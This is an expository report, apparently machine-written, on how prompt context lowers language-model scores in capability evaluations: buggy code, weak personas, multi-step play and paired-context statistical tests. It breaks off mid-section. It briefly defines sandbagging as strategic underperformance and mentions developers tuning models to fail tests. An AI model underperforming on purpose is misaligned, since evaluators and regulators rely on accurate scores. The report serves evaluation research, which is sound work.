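# When the prompt makes a language model look weaker than it is: context-induced underperformance in capability evaluations

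## How a prompt can hide what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, score its answers and draw a conclusion about its ability. Developers and regulators may then use that conclusion to decide how to release or restrict the model. Language models answer by continuing a text, so the score depends partly on the text that comes before the task. Context-induced underperformance occurs when something in that text lowers the score below what the model could have reached.

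In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a language model with extra training on Python code, on 158 short programming problems. Each problem came with a description and a set of tests that a correct program had to pass. In one condition, the prompt opened with three other problems and their correct solutions. In the other, the three solutions contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. These programs compiled and often ran without errors, but gave a wrong answer. Codex then had to solve the same problem in both conditions. It wrote working code less often after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding a comment to the prompt that asked for correct code even if the earlier code had bugs recovered a little of the loss.

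The model was the same in both conditions, so an evaluator who had seen only the answers that followed buggy code would have underestimated Codex's programming ability. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, gives the likely reason. In the text used to train such models, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so for a model trained to predict text accurately, another bug can be the better continuation. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that they impaired the model's performance, in which case Codex would not really have been able to write good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code used to train Codex contains many similar bugs, but they did not measure this.

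### Capability, elicitation and the causes of a low score

Capability means what a model can do under the most favourable fair conditions, rather than what it does on one prompt. Fair conditions must exclude help that supplies the ability from outside. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on far less data than the original training used, or by another technique that draws on existing abilities without adding new ones. A model also counts as capable of a task if it succeeds at another task that requires the first. There is no sharp distinction between drawing out an ability and teaching it, and a long enough fine-tuning run will teach it.

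*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a related definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it on some occasion. The word "tried" needs careful interpretation when the system is a text predictor, because the system may be trying to do something other than the user's task. Chen and colleagues describe Codex as closer to trying to continue the prompt than to trying to help the user, and they expected it to "complete confused code with confused code" even if it could write better code.

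Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning, optimised prompts, groups of agents working together and access to suitable tools as methods. Nobody can try every method, so an evaluation gives a lower bound on capability, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues about the tests that AI providers run on their own models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim applies only to the test configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited the capability. Barring leaked answers and luck, a success therefore shows that the model can solve the problem, but a failure shows only that it did not solve it with that prompt and those tools.

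This report discusses both base models and assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers at companies such as Anthropic turn a base model into an assistant. A base model has only been through pre-training, where it learned to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. In the next phase, post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Much of this training uses replies that the model itself has produced.

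A model can score low because it cannot do the task, in which case no fair prompt will help. It can also score low because it is imitating weak work. The model has the ability, but the context looks like the beginning of something by a careless or unskilled author, and the model continues in the same style without any aim of doing badly. A third possibility is that the poor answer serves a purpose. This is usually called sandbagging, which van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Sandbagging* as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". They point out that a model's developer may have as much reason as the model to want a low score, for example when a high score on a dangerous skill would bring restrictions. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so telling them apart requires separate tests.

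### The model as a mixture of authors

Suppose that a model has learned to predict text by many authors of unequal skill. The text seldom states how good its author was, but it contains many hints, and a good predictor will use them. A skill cue is anything in the context that suggests how competent the author, player or speaker is, such as a buggy line of code or a chess player's rating at the head of a game record. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models can infer properties of a text's likely author from such hints, and that these inferred properties then shape what the models write next.

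Write s for the author's skill, x for the context and y for the continuation. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over possible authors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(y \mid x, s)\, p(s \mid x)$$

Here p(y | x, s) is the probability that an author of skill s would write y after x, and p(s | x) is the probability that the author has skill s, given the context x. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form for dialogue, where the hidden quantity is the speaker's state of mind, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

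Some invented numbers show what this does to a test score. Let skilled authors solve 90% of a set of problems and unskilled authors 30%. After a neutral prompt the model gives "skilled" a probability of 0.8. Its expected score is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

or 78%. Now add to the prompt one buggy line, of a kind that unskilled authors write four times as often as skilled ones. By Bayes' rule the odds on "skilled", which stood at 4 to 1, fall by a factor of four to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. The expected score becomes

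$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

The buggy line lowered the score by 18 points, but the model has lost no knowledge. It still predicts skilled work as well as before and now gives that prediction less weight. A second buggy line, if it counts as independent evidence, lowers the probability of "skilled" to 0.2 and the score to 42%. More buggy lines cannot push the score below 30%, which is the unskilled author's score.

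Even a neutral prompt with no buggy code in it can hide some of a model's ability. If a model would score 90% when certain that it was continuing a skilled author's work, but scores 78% on a neutral prompt, the evaluator underestimates it by 12 points. Codex showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues judged that it wrote significantly worse code than it could, even when the prompt contained no example solutions.

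The arithmetic also suggests why the gap might widen as models grow. The loss is the shift in probability times the difference in the model's accuracy when it imitates a skilled author rather than an unskilled one, here 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points. A small model that scores 50% when imitating a skilled author and 25% when imitating an unskilled one would lose 7.5 points to the same shift. Better models imitate the skilled author more accurately, so they can lose more, and they may also be more sensitive to the cue. Their absolute scores still rise. *Inverse Scaling* notes that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller versions did, but fell further behind their own results after clean prompts.

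The weighted average describes answers sampled in proportion to their probability, but evaluators often set the model to favour its most likely answers. Unskilled authors make many different mistakes, so the correct answer may remain the single most likely one after the probability has shifted, and the score may then hardly change. The score may also drop abruptly once one common mistake becomes more likely than the correct answer. Chen and colleagues still found the gap when they sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely continuations.

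Andreas tested how far a real network behaves like the formula, using a toy case in which the answer is easy to check. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author: some accept a set of statements A, some accept a different set B, and some accept everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten statements. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who had written each one. When the network generated new articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who accepts everything. A simple classifier that looked at the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time. So the network had inferred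 the type of author from the text alone, and that inference largely determined what it wrote.

Andreas's example from a real model uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith and included truthful examples, and it fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions, so context alone produced a spread of almost 40 points. TruthfulQA favours a large effect because its questions were chosen to have a popular false answer that the model could imitate. The Professor Smith prompt also changed the examples and the stated aim, so it is unclear how much the professor contributed. Even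 with that prompt, 42% of the answers were not truthful, possibly because the model did not know the correct ones.

The mixture account is a model of behaviour, not an established description of what happens inside the network, and Andreas says that current models only approximate it. *R$^2$A* (2026), a method for training models to adopt personas, similarly splits behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it, and describes the split as a functional decomposition that need not match separate modules. Some findings fit poorly with the idea that a model chooses among familiar authors. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up the characters' habits, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning crows or bees after an unrelated trigger. It is hard to think of any author in the original training text who would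 do that. A drop in programming performance after faulty code can also have causes other than a guess about the author. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) suggests that a model may overlook a small change and write the usual continuation, which no longer works. An evaluator can test the formula's predictions, but a fall in the score alone does not confirm the formula.

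### Choosing a move as if later moves will be weak

Many evaluations involve a series of steps rather than a single answer, as in a proof, a game or a long programming job. In such tasks a predictive model can go wrong even when the prompt explicitly calls for success. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this problem predictor-policy incoherence (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The model picks each action as if a weaker player would pick the later ones.

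Their example is a three-round game in which the player lays down a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. The best opening is a diamond if the player then lays two more.

Now train a model on the games of players who choose every card at random, and ask it to play like a winner. (In practice this means placing a marker of success at the start of the record and letting the model fill in the moves.) A random player who opens with a diamond completes the set a quarter of the time, while one who opens with a heart wins half the time. Both openings are equally common, so among winning games the share that opened with a diamond is

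$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

The model therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time, less often than the random players did. Yet it plays perfectly after a diamond, because the only winning games that begin that way continue with two more diamonds. It usually avoids the best opening because of mistakes the random players made afterward, which the model would not make.

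The prediction is correct about the players in the data, so neither a bigger model nor more records of the same players would help. Douglas and colleagues conclude that such a system will tend to avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. By analogy, a model that writes proofs might pass over a short argument that most writers would botch and begin a longer, safer one, though Douglas and colleagues did not test that case. Each move may look sensible on its own, but the caution would suit a weak player, so predictor-policy incoherence belongs with the imitation of weak work.

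Training the model on its own play removes the problem. In each round, the model plays games and is then trained on the ones it won. After the step above, a diamond opening wins every time and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 |
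| Model, asked to play like a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

An evaluator who tested the model before any retraining would have recorded a win rate of 67%, even though the model never loses when someone places the first diamond for it.

Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that repeatedly retraining a model on its successful attempts converges on an optimal policy. Their proof covers tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, where success or failure is settled at the end, and it assumes that the initial policy gives every action some chance. The last condition matters because an action the model never takes can't appear in its successful attempts.

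A related failure, the auto-suggestive delusion, occurs when a model treats its own action as evidence about a past event that it never observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert that leave out what the expert had been told. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only guess, but it then predicts the prize with certainty, because in the records the expert's choice always matched the prize's location. The correct probability is still one half. Douglas and colleagues give a version for language models, in which a model guesses at random that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then bases the rest of its answer on that guess. On a long task, an early error of this kind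 can harm performance well beyond the step where it happened.

Both problems also appeared in small networks that Douglas and colleagues trained on games. One network learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games, and they asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Over the same rounds, their measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it makes it harder to attribute the better play to lower incoherence. Another network had to open a lock with a partly unknown code, after learning from experts who knew the whole code. Training on its own attempts cut the delusion measure to about an eighth of its earlier value,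 but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

### What post-training should change, and by how much

Post-training ought to weaken the imitation of weak authors, because it largely fixes which author the model imitates. Marks and colleagues describe it as taking one of the many characters that a base model can simulate, the Assistant, and making that character more helpful and more accurate. Kang and colleagues say that the personality part of the hidden state in their formula is largely independent of the context after instruction tuning (post-training on requests and good replies). A buggy line should then be little evidence about the author of the next line, since the model has learned that the Assistant writes it.

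This could happen in two ways, which would have different effects in an evaluation. Post-training might stop the context from counting as evidence about the author, so that skill cues would do nothing. Or it might only make "skilled" very probable initially. If that initial probability is raised from 0.8 to 0.99 in the worked example, one buggy line lowers the score by less than 2 points instead of 18. But four such lines, if each is independent evidence, still reduce the probability of "skilled" to 0.28 and the score to about 47%. The second kind of model would therefore pass a test with one planted bug but fail in a badly written project.

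Measurements show that post-training clearly moves models away from imitation. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that rewards replies people prefer, predict ordinary text worse than their base models, and that extra training on text prediction does not fully restore the ability. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on human conversation. The base models assigned about the same probability to human text as to their own output, while the tuned versions assigned a much higher probability to their own. Both studies measured distance from human writing in general, and neither tested whether a cue about skill still lowers the quality of a model's work on a task.

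Other evidence suggests that mechanisms from pre-training remain in the model after post-training. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pre-training still shifted the behaviour of the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues cite work in which some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, moved a model away from its usual Assistant character, though they are unsure how complete their own account is. If context can change the character, it may also change how competent that character is.

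For predictor-policy incoherence the case is more direct, since training a model on its own outputs, with feedback about how they turned out, is close to the procedure in the theorem. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why such training improves capabilities. But their proof is about the limit of unlimited rounds, and the speed depends on the task. If a heart opening in the card game won 90% of the time instead of half, each round of retraining would multiply the odds on the diamond by only 1.11, and the model would need 13 rounds instead of one to open with a diamond at least half the time. Developers stop after a finite amount of training, reward what people or automatic checks approve of, and train on tasks that may not resemble the evaluator's. Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to later work.

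Theory gives the direction of the change but not its size, which has to be measured in experiments on the model in question. Context still has some effect in current systems. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained coding agents write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. Unrelated kinds of flaws made little difference, so the agents seem to be copying a nearby pattern more than inferring that the author is careless.

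## Testing whether the context lowers a score

The most direct test uses paired contexts, two versions of the same item that differ only in one cue about the author's skill. If the model solves fewer items in the version that suggests a weak author, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the context lowered the score. Finding out why is harder, because a change of wording usually changes several things at once.

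### Deciding what to estimate

An evaluator first has to decide whether to measure the best the model can do or how well it typically performs in use. Tests for dangerous capabilities need to measure the best performance, because a person who wants to misuse a model can try many prompts and keep the ones that work. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, adds in its elicitation guidelines that someone may steal a model and fine-tune it, and that a developer may have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test. A company choosing a coding assistant cares more about typical performance.

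Whether to remove a skill cue depends on the aim of the evaluation. If the aim is to find the best the model can do, a cue that lowers the score is a fault in the test, and the evaluator should remove it. But if the evaluator wants to predict performance in use, and users' projects are full of buggy code, the test should contain buggy code too, and the lower score is part of the result.

The aim of an evaluation also affects how far the prompt may vary between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the European Union, addresses this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt gives little evidence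 of a model's ability. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues likewise argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) that giving every model the same unoptimised prompt can mislead, since companies commonly tune the prompt to the model they use.

The scoring rule also affects how large the drop appears. Suppose a weak cue cuts the chance of solving an item from 80% to 40% on each attempt, which halves the average score. If the evaluator instead allows ten independent attempts and counts the item as solved when any one succeeds (pass@10), the score falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%. Pass@10 is closer to what an attacker could achieve when wrong answers are easy to detect, for example by running the code. But an evaluator who used only pass@10 would miss the cue's effect on ordinary users, who mostly take the first answer.

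Finally, the evaluator has to say which questions the result covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards institute NIST released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to a difference in scores between two contexts. Showing that buggy code in the prompt lowers a model's score on 400 particular programming problems takes less evidence than showing that it does so on similar problems in general.

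### Building the versions

The next step is to list the skill cues already in the test. Some are in the instructions, such as a role for the model or a description of the user. Others are in the files the model has to work on, or come from the scaffold, which is the software that passes tasks, tools and results to the model. The session history can also contain cues, including the model's earlier mistakes. The evaluator should read the complete text that reaches the model, since the scaffold may add text that isn't in the written test item.

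The evaluator then writes a weak, a neutral and a strong version of each item. For a set of mathematics problems, the prompt could introduce the solution as the work of a student who "failed", "sat" or "topped" last year's exam. The three versions differ by only one word, and none helps with the problem. Cues in files take more effort to prepare. For example, an evaluator might make a secure and an insecure copy of the same code repository.

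The difference between the neutral and weak scores is the loss that the weak cue causes. The difference between the strong and neutral scores shows whether the ordinary prompt was already hiding some ability. The evaluator should also run the test's original prompt, without the added sentence, to connect the experiment to the reported score.

A second neutral version, with a harmless change such as "took" for "sat", helps check the procedure, because scores often change with small differences in wording that have nothing to do with skill. If the scores for "took" and "sat" differ by 4 points, a 5-point gap between "failed" and "sat" is weak evidence about skill.

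The model must also run under the same conditions for both versions. The International Network warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. An evaluator who ran all the neutral items in March and all the ones with the cue in April could mistake a change at the provider for an effect of the cue. Mixing the versions in one run, with the same provider, settings and limit on answer length, avoids this. If another language model grades the answers, it should see them without the cue, because the word "failed" may lower the grade even when the answer is no worse.

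### Comparing item by item

Suppose an evaluator runs 400 items once in the neutral version and once in the weak version, with these results:

| | Solved in weak version | Not solved in weak version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in neutral version | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Not solved in neutral version | 36 | 104 | 140 |
| Total | 236 | 164 | 400 |

The model scored 65% in the neutral version and 59% in the weak one, a gap of 6 points. The 304 items with the same result in both versions don't contribute to the gap, which comes entirely from the other 96. If the cue had no effect, those 96 should split about evenly between the two versions. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

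$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-36)^2}{60+36} = \frac{576}{96} = 6.0$$

If the cue made no difference, a value this large would turn up in about 1.4% of such experiments (p ≈ 0.014). The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample of items to another, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(60+36) - (60-36)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from roughly 1 to 11 points. So the cue probably lowered the score, but the loss could be trivial or large.

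Pairing makes the comparison much more precise because it removes the variation in difficulty between items. If the evaluator treated 65% and 59% as scores from two separate sets of 400 items, the interval would run from about −1 to 13 points and include zero. These calculations assume that the items are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage or program, the evaluator should treat them as a group when calculating the interval.

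The 36 items that the model solved only in the weak version don't show that the weak cue helped with them. An item that the model solves half the time in either version has a one in four chance of ending up in that cell after a single run. Repeated runs reduce this noise. The evaluator runs each item, say, ten times in each version, takes the share of successes in each, and subtracts one share from the other. The average of these differences is the gap, and their spread across items gives its standard error. (McNemar's test applies only to the single-run case.)

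The extra runs reduce only run-to-run noise. If the cue had the same effect on every item, all the variation would be noise of this kind, and ten runs would cut the standard error from 2.4 points to about 0.8. If the cue instead lowers scores on some items and raises them on others, more runs will measure its effect on each item more precisely, but a better estimate of its effect on new items requires testing more items. More runs are enough for a claim about the 400 items alone.

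A small test can rule out only large losses. With 100 items and the same rate of disagreement between versions, the interval would extend about 9.5 points on either side of the measured gap, so a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a loss of 9 points. With one run per item, the evaluator would need about 515 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, and about 2,100 items for a gap of 3 points. The International Network recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before choosing the number of items.

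Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests ten separate cues that have no effect, using a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The evaluator should name the main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory, or apply a stricter threshold.

### Other causes of a gap

A reliable gap shows that something about the weak version lowered the score. To attribute the gap to the skill cue, the evaluator has to rule out other differences between the versions.

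The model may score lower on the weak version because the task is harder. If it has to extend a buggy program, it may need to find and fix the bugs before its own code can work, and a skilled programmer would also score lower. Evaluators can put the bugs in code that the new function never uses, or have skilled people attempt both versions. If their scores drop as much as the model's, the extra difficulty may explain the gap.

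The versions of the prompt may also contain different information. Correct worked examples suggest that the author is competent, but they also show a method and an answer format, and wrong examples may lead the model to use a wrong method. An evaluator can put the facts and format instructions in a separate block that stays the same in every version, and put the cue only in text that doesn't affect what the right answer is.

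The score may also fall because the context distracts the model. Spelling mistakes, confused comments and long apologies suggest a weak author, but they also give the model irrelevant text to process. Evaluators can separate these two effects with a control prompt that contains the same amount of irrelevant text, written competently. If the score falls as much with the control prompt, the cause is distraction.

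In a large project, the model may be following the existing code's conventions. Good engineers often do this even when the conventions are poor, and users often want them to. The evaluator can add the same sentence to every version of the prompt, stating that correctness matters more than consistency with the existing code. If the gap disappears, the model probably took consistency to be part of the task; if it remains, that explanation is harder to support. When Chen and colleagues asked Codex for correct code, it recovered only a little of its lost score, though Codex had little training in following instructions.

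Format and answer length can change scores even when the prompt contains no suggestion about the model's skill. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. He then reran those problems on four large and three small models and asked for short answers, such as under 50 words for mathematics or a letter and one sentence for multiple choice. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. Hakim concludes that the large models' longer answers had introduced errors. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, so some written reasoning still seemed to help.

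The 26-point gain probably exaggerates the effect. Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them, and he used a setting that makes a model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so even a meaningless change of wording would probably have turned some failures into successes. He also chose the large models partly for their tendency to overexplain, and he describes the reduction in the gap between large and small models as an upper bound. The brief prompts also changed the answer format. The standard multiple-choice prompt did not ask for a letter, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it could not find one, so part of the gain may come from answers that became easier to score. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but the error rate could be higher among long answers to the selected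 problems. If brevity changed nothing on the other 1,370 problems, which he did not test, the gain over the whole set would be about 2 points.

Even a smaller effect of this kind could distort a test of skill cues. A prompt that mentions a beginner may lead to a longer explanation, and the extra length may then cause the errors. The evaluator should therefore compare the lengths of both prompts and answers across versions, and repeat the test with the same word limit in every version to see whether the gap depends on length.

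Language can have an even larger effect. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had models play simple games against themselves, with each side receiving the game in a different language. The board, rules and legal moves stayed the same, and native speakers checked the translations. The researchers tested three small open models on six games in eight languages, with 400 matches for each ordered pair of languages. They assigned each language to both the first and second player to cancel out the advantage of moving first. They also ran matches with the same language on both sides to measure how much the results vary by chance.

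If language made no difference, each side would win equally often. Each language's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games, so scores could range from −1 to 1. English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. The gap between a model's best and worst languages averaged 0.46, ranging from 0.13 in a simplified form of poker to 1.07 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. A player that made an illegal move and failed to correct it lost at once, so some of these losses may reflect trouble with the format rather than poor strategy.

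Cheng and colleagues then tried to recover the lost performance. In noughts and crosses, one of the models scored −0.22 when it read and reasoned in German, and 0.25 when it read and reasoned in English. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, it scored 0.20, which recovers 89% of the difference. In a second board game the recovery was 60%, and in poker the difference was too small for the percentages to mean much. So the model had much of the board-game skill but failed to use it when reasoning in German.

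A model's results could differ between languages even if it made no guess about the author's competence. Across languages, its results in the games correlated with its scores on ordinary multilingual tests, which suggests that it handles some languages better than others. An evaluator who signals a weak author with clumsy English or a learner's grammar therefore changes both the language and the apparent skill. Stating the author's skill in a plain sentence avoids changing both at once.

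Once the evaluator has excluded these alternatives, they can attribute the gap to the cue, but they still don't know whether the model imitated a weak author or underperformed for a purpose. To find out, they would also have to vary the consequences of a low score.

### Searching for a better prompt without inflating the score

An evaluator who finds that the context lowers a score will usually look for a better prompt. This search can lead to the opposite error, a reported score higher than the model's real performance with any of the prompts tried.

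Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model's true accuracy with each of them is 60%. Each prompt gets its own 200 randomly chosen items. By luck alone the measured scores will differ, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt should show about 66%. Nothing has improved, and on new items the winning prompt will again score about 60%.

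The inflation is as large as the gap in the paired example. An evaluator who tried 20 neutral prompts, kept the best score and compared it with the score from a single weak prompt would find a gap of about 6 points even if the cue had no effect. Searching for the most damaging weak prompt and comparing it with a single neutral prompt would produce the same false result.

Running every prompt on the same 200 items reduces the inflation, because an easy set of items raises all the scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 should be about 64.6%. Smaller tests increase the inflation, and with 50 separate items for each prompt, the best score would be about 73%.

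The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on a separate, held-out set. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no item in more than one group. It presents these shares as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items usually matters more.

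That number may determine whether a paired test can detect the effect. A quarter of a 400-item benchmark is 100 items, which gives the interval of plus or minus 9.5 points calculated above. An evaluator who wants to measure a modest effect should keep most of the items for the final comparison, or find more. If the evaluator tries several wordings of the weak skill cues, they should also use the tuning items to choose among them.

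### What current guidance asks for

Most of the published guidance is about the risk of underestimating a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full capability elicitation among the elements that recur in developers' safety policies, meaning that developers intend to run evaluations that do not underestimate what the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI's checklist for its own elicitation experiments requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaked test data, and researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.

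Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first work on a development set, where they may improve the prompts, tools and training, and then move to a separate test set. They sort the model's failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or an instruction cut short by a software bug, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt performance on others. Evaluators correct spurious failures even on the test set, but they don't correct real ones.

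A loss caused by a skill cue would usually count as spurious, since a small change to the prompt removes it. Correcting such failures by hand is risky because the corrections can only raise the score. METR acknowledges that its method overestimates a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and underestimates it if they make the opposite mistake. Paired contexts give an evaluator a better reason for classifying a failure as real or spurious than a judgement about one transcript. METR described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. The International Network still referred readers to METR's example protocol in 2026.

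In January 2026, NIST published a draft on practices for automated benchmark tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's document of July 2026 builds on that draft. It warns that models may behave differently when the prompt contains signs of a test, and recommends that evaluators report any remarks showing that the model has noticed. But neither the Network's document nor METR's guidelines calls for comparing a model's scores in contexts that suggest a weak author and a strong one. An evaluator who follows them will discover that signs of a weak author lower the score only if someone happens to remove those signs while improving the prompt.

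### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the test was fair and to run it again. The evaluator should state whether the score describes the best or the typical performance, and give the full text of every prompt version, including anything the scaffold added. The International Network also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether the model's safeguards were on. It asks evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's answers and any automatic grading, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. The record of discarded settings matters because the expected best score rises with the number of prompts tried.

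The four counts in the table above are more useful to report than two percentages, because readers can use them to calculate the gap, the test result and the interval. With repeated runs, the equivalent is a file listing each item's success rate in each version. Publishing transcripts lets others look for errors that the evaluators missed. NIST suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks when evaluators want to keep the rest of the test secret.

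Some commitments are more credible if the evaluator makes them before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterward. For a test of skill cues, the registration would name the main comparison, the number of items and runs, and the rules for excluding a run. At the end of the process, METR asks evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have a second team try to do so.

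The result of the worked example could be reported as follows, with invented figures: "On 400 held-out items with one attempt each, describing the author as a student who failed the exam lowered accuracy from 65% to 59%, a difference of 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11). We chose this wording from four candidates, using separate items. Accuracy with a second neutral wording differed from accuracy with the first by 1 point." Without the last two sentences, a reader could not tell a real effect from a lucky choice of prompt.

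## Checking the role the model is given and the user it is told about

A system prompt, the text that a developer or evaluator places before the conversation, often contains skill cues. It may tell the model to act as a tax expert or as a tutor for ten-year-olds, and it may describe the user as a professor or as someone who left school early. Naming a weak role or a weak user lowers accuracy in some models and hardly changes it in others. Evaluators should distinguish this from the effect of telling a model to stay within a weak role's limits, which can lower its score a great deal.

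### Expert and weak roles

Researchers first gave models expert roles in the hope of raising scores. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported that role-play beat the plain question on most of twelve benchmarks. It attributed the gain to role-play leading the model to reason step by step, so the gain need not come from imitating a more skilled author. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement from adding a persona to the system prompt. Any rewording changes scores a little, which could explain some of the disagreement. To check for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Behaviour varied more across the personas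 than across the paraphrases, so roles have some effect beyond that of rewording, though not necessarily a helpful one.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, tested weak roles as well as expert ones. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with a doctorate in the field score 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten answers per question. Six models answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The expert prompts called the model a "world-class expert" in some subject. The weak roles were a layperson with "no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

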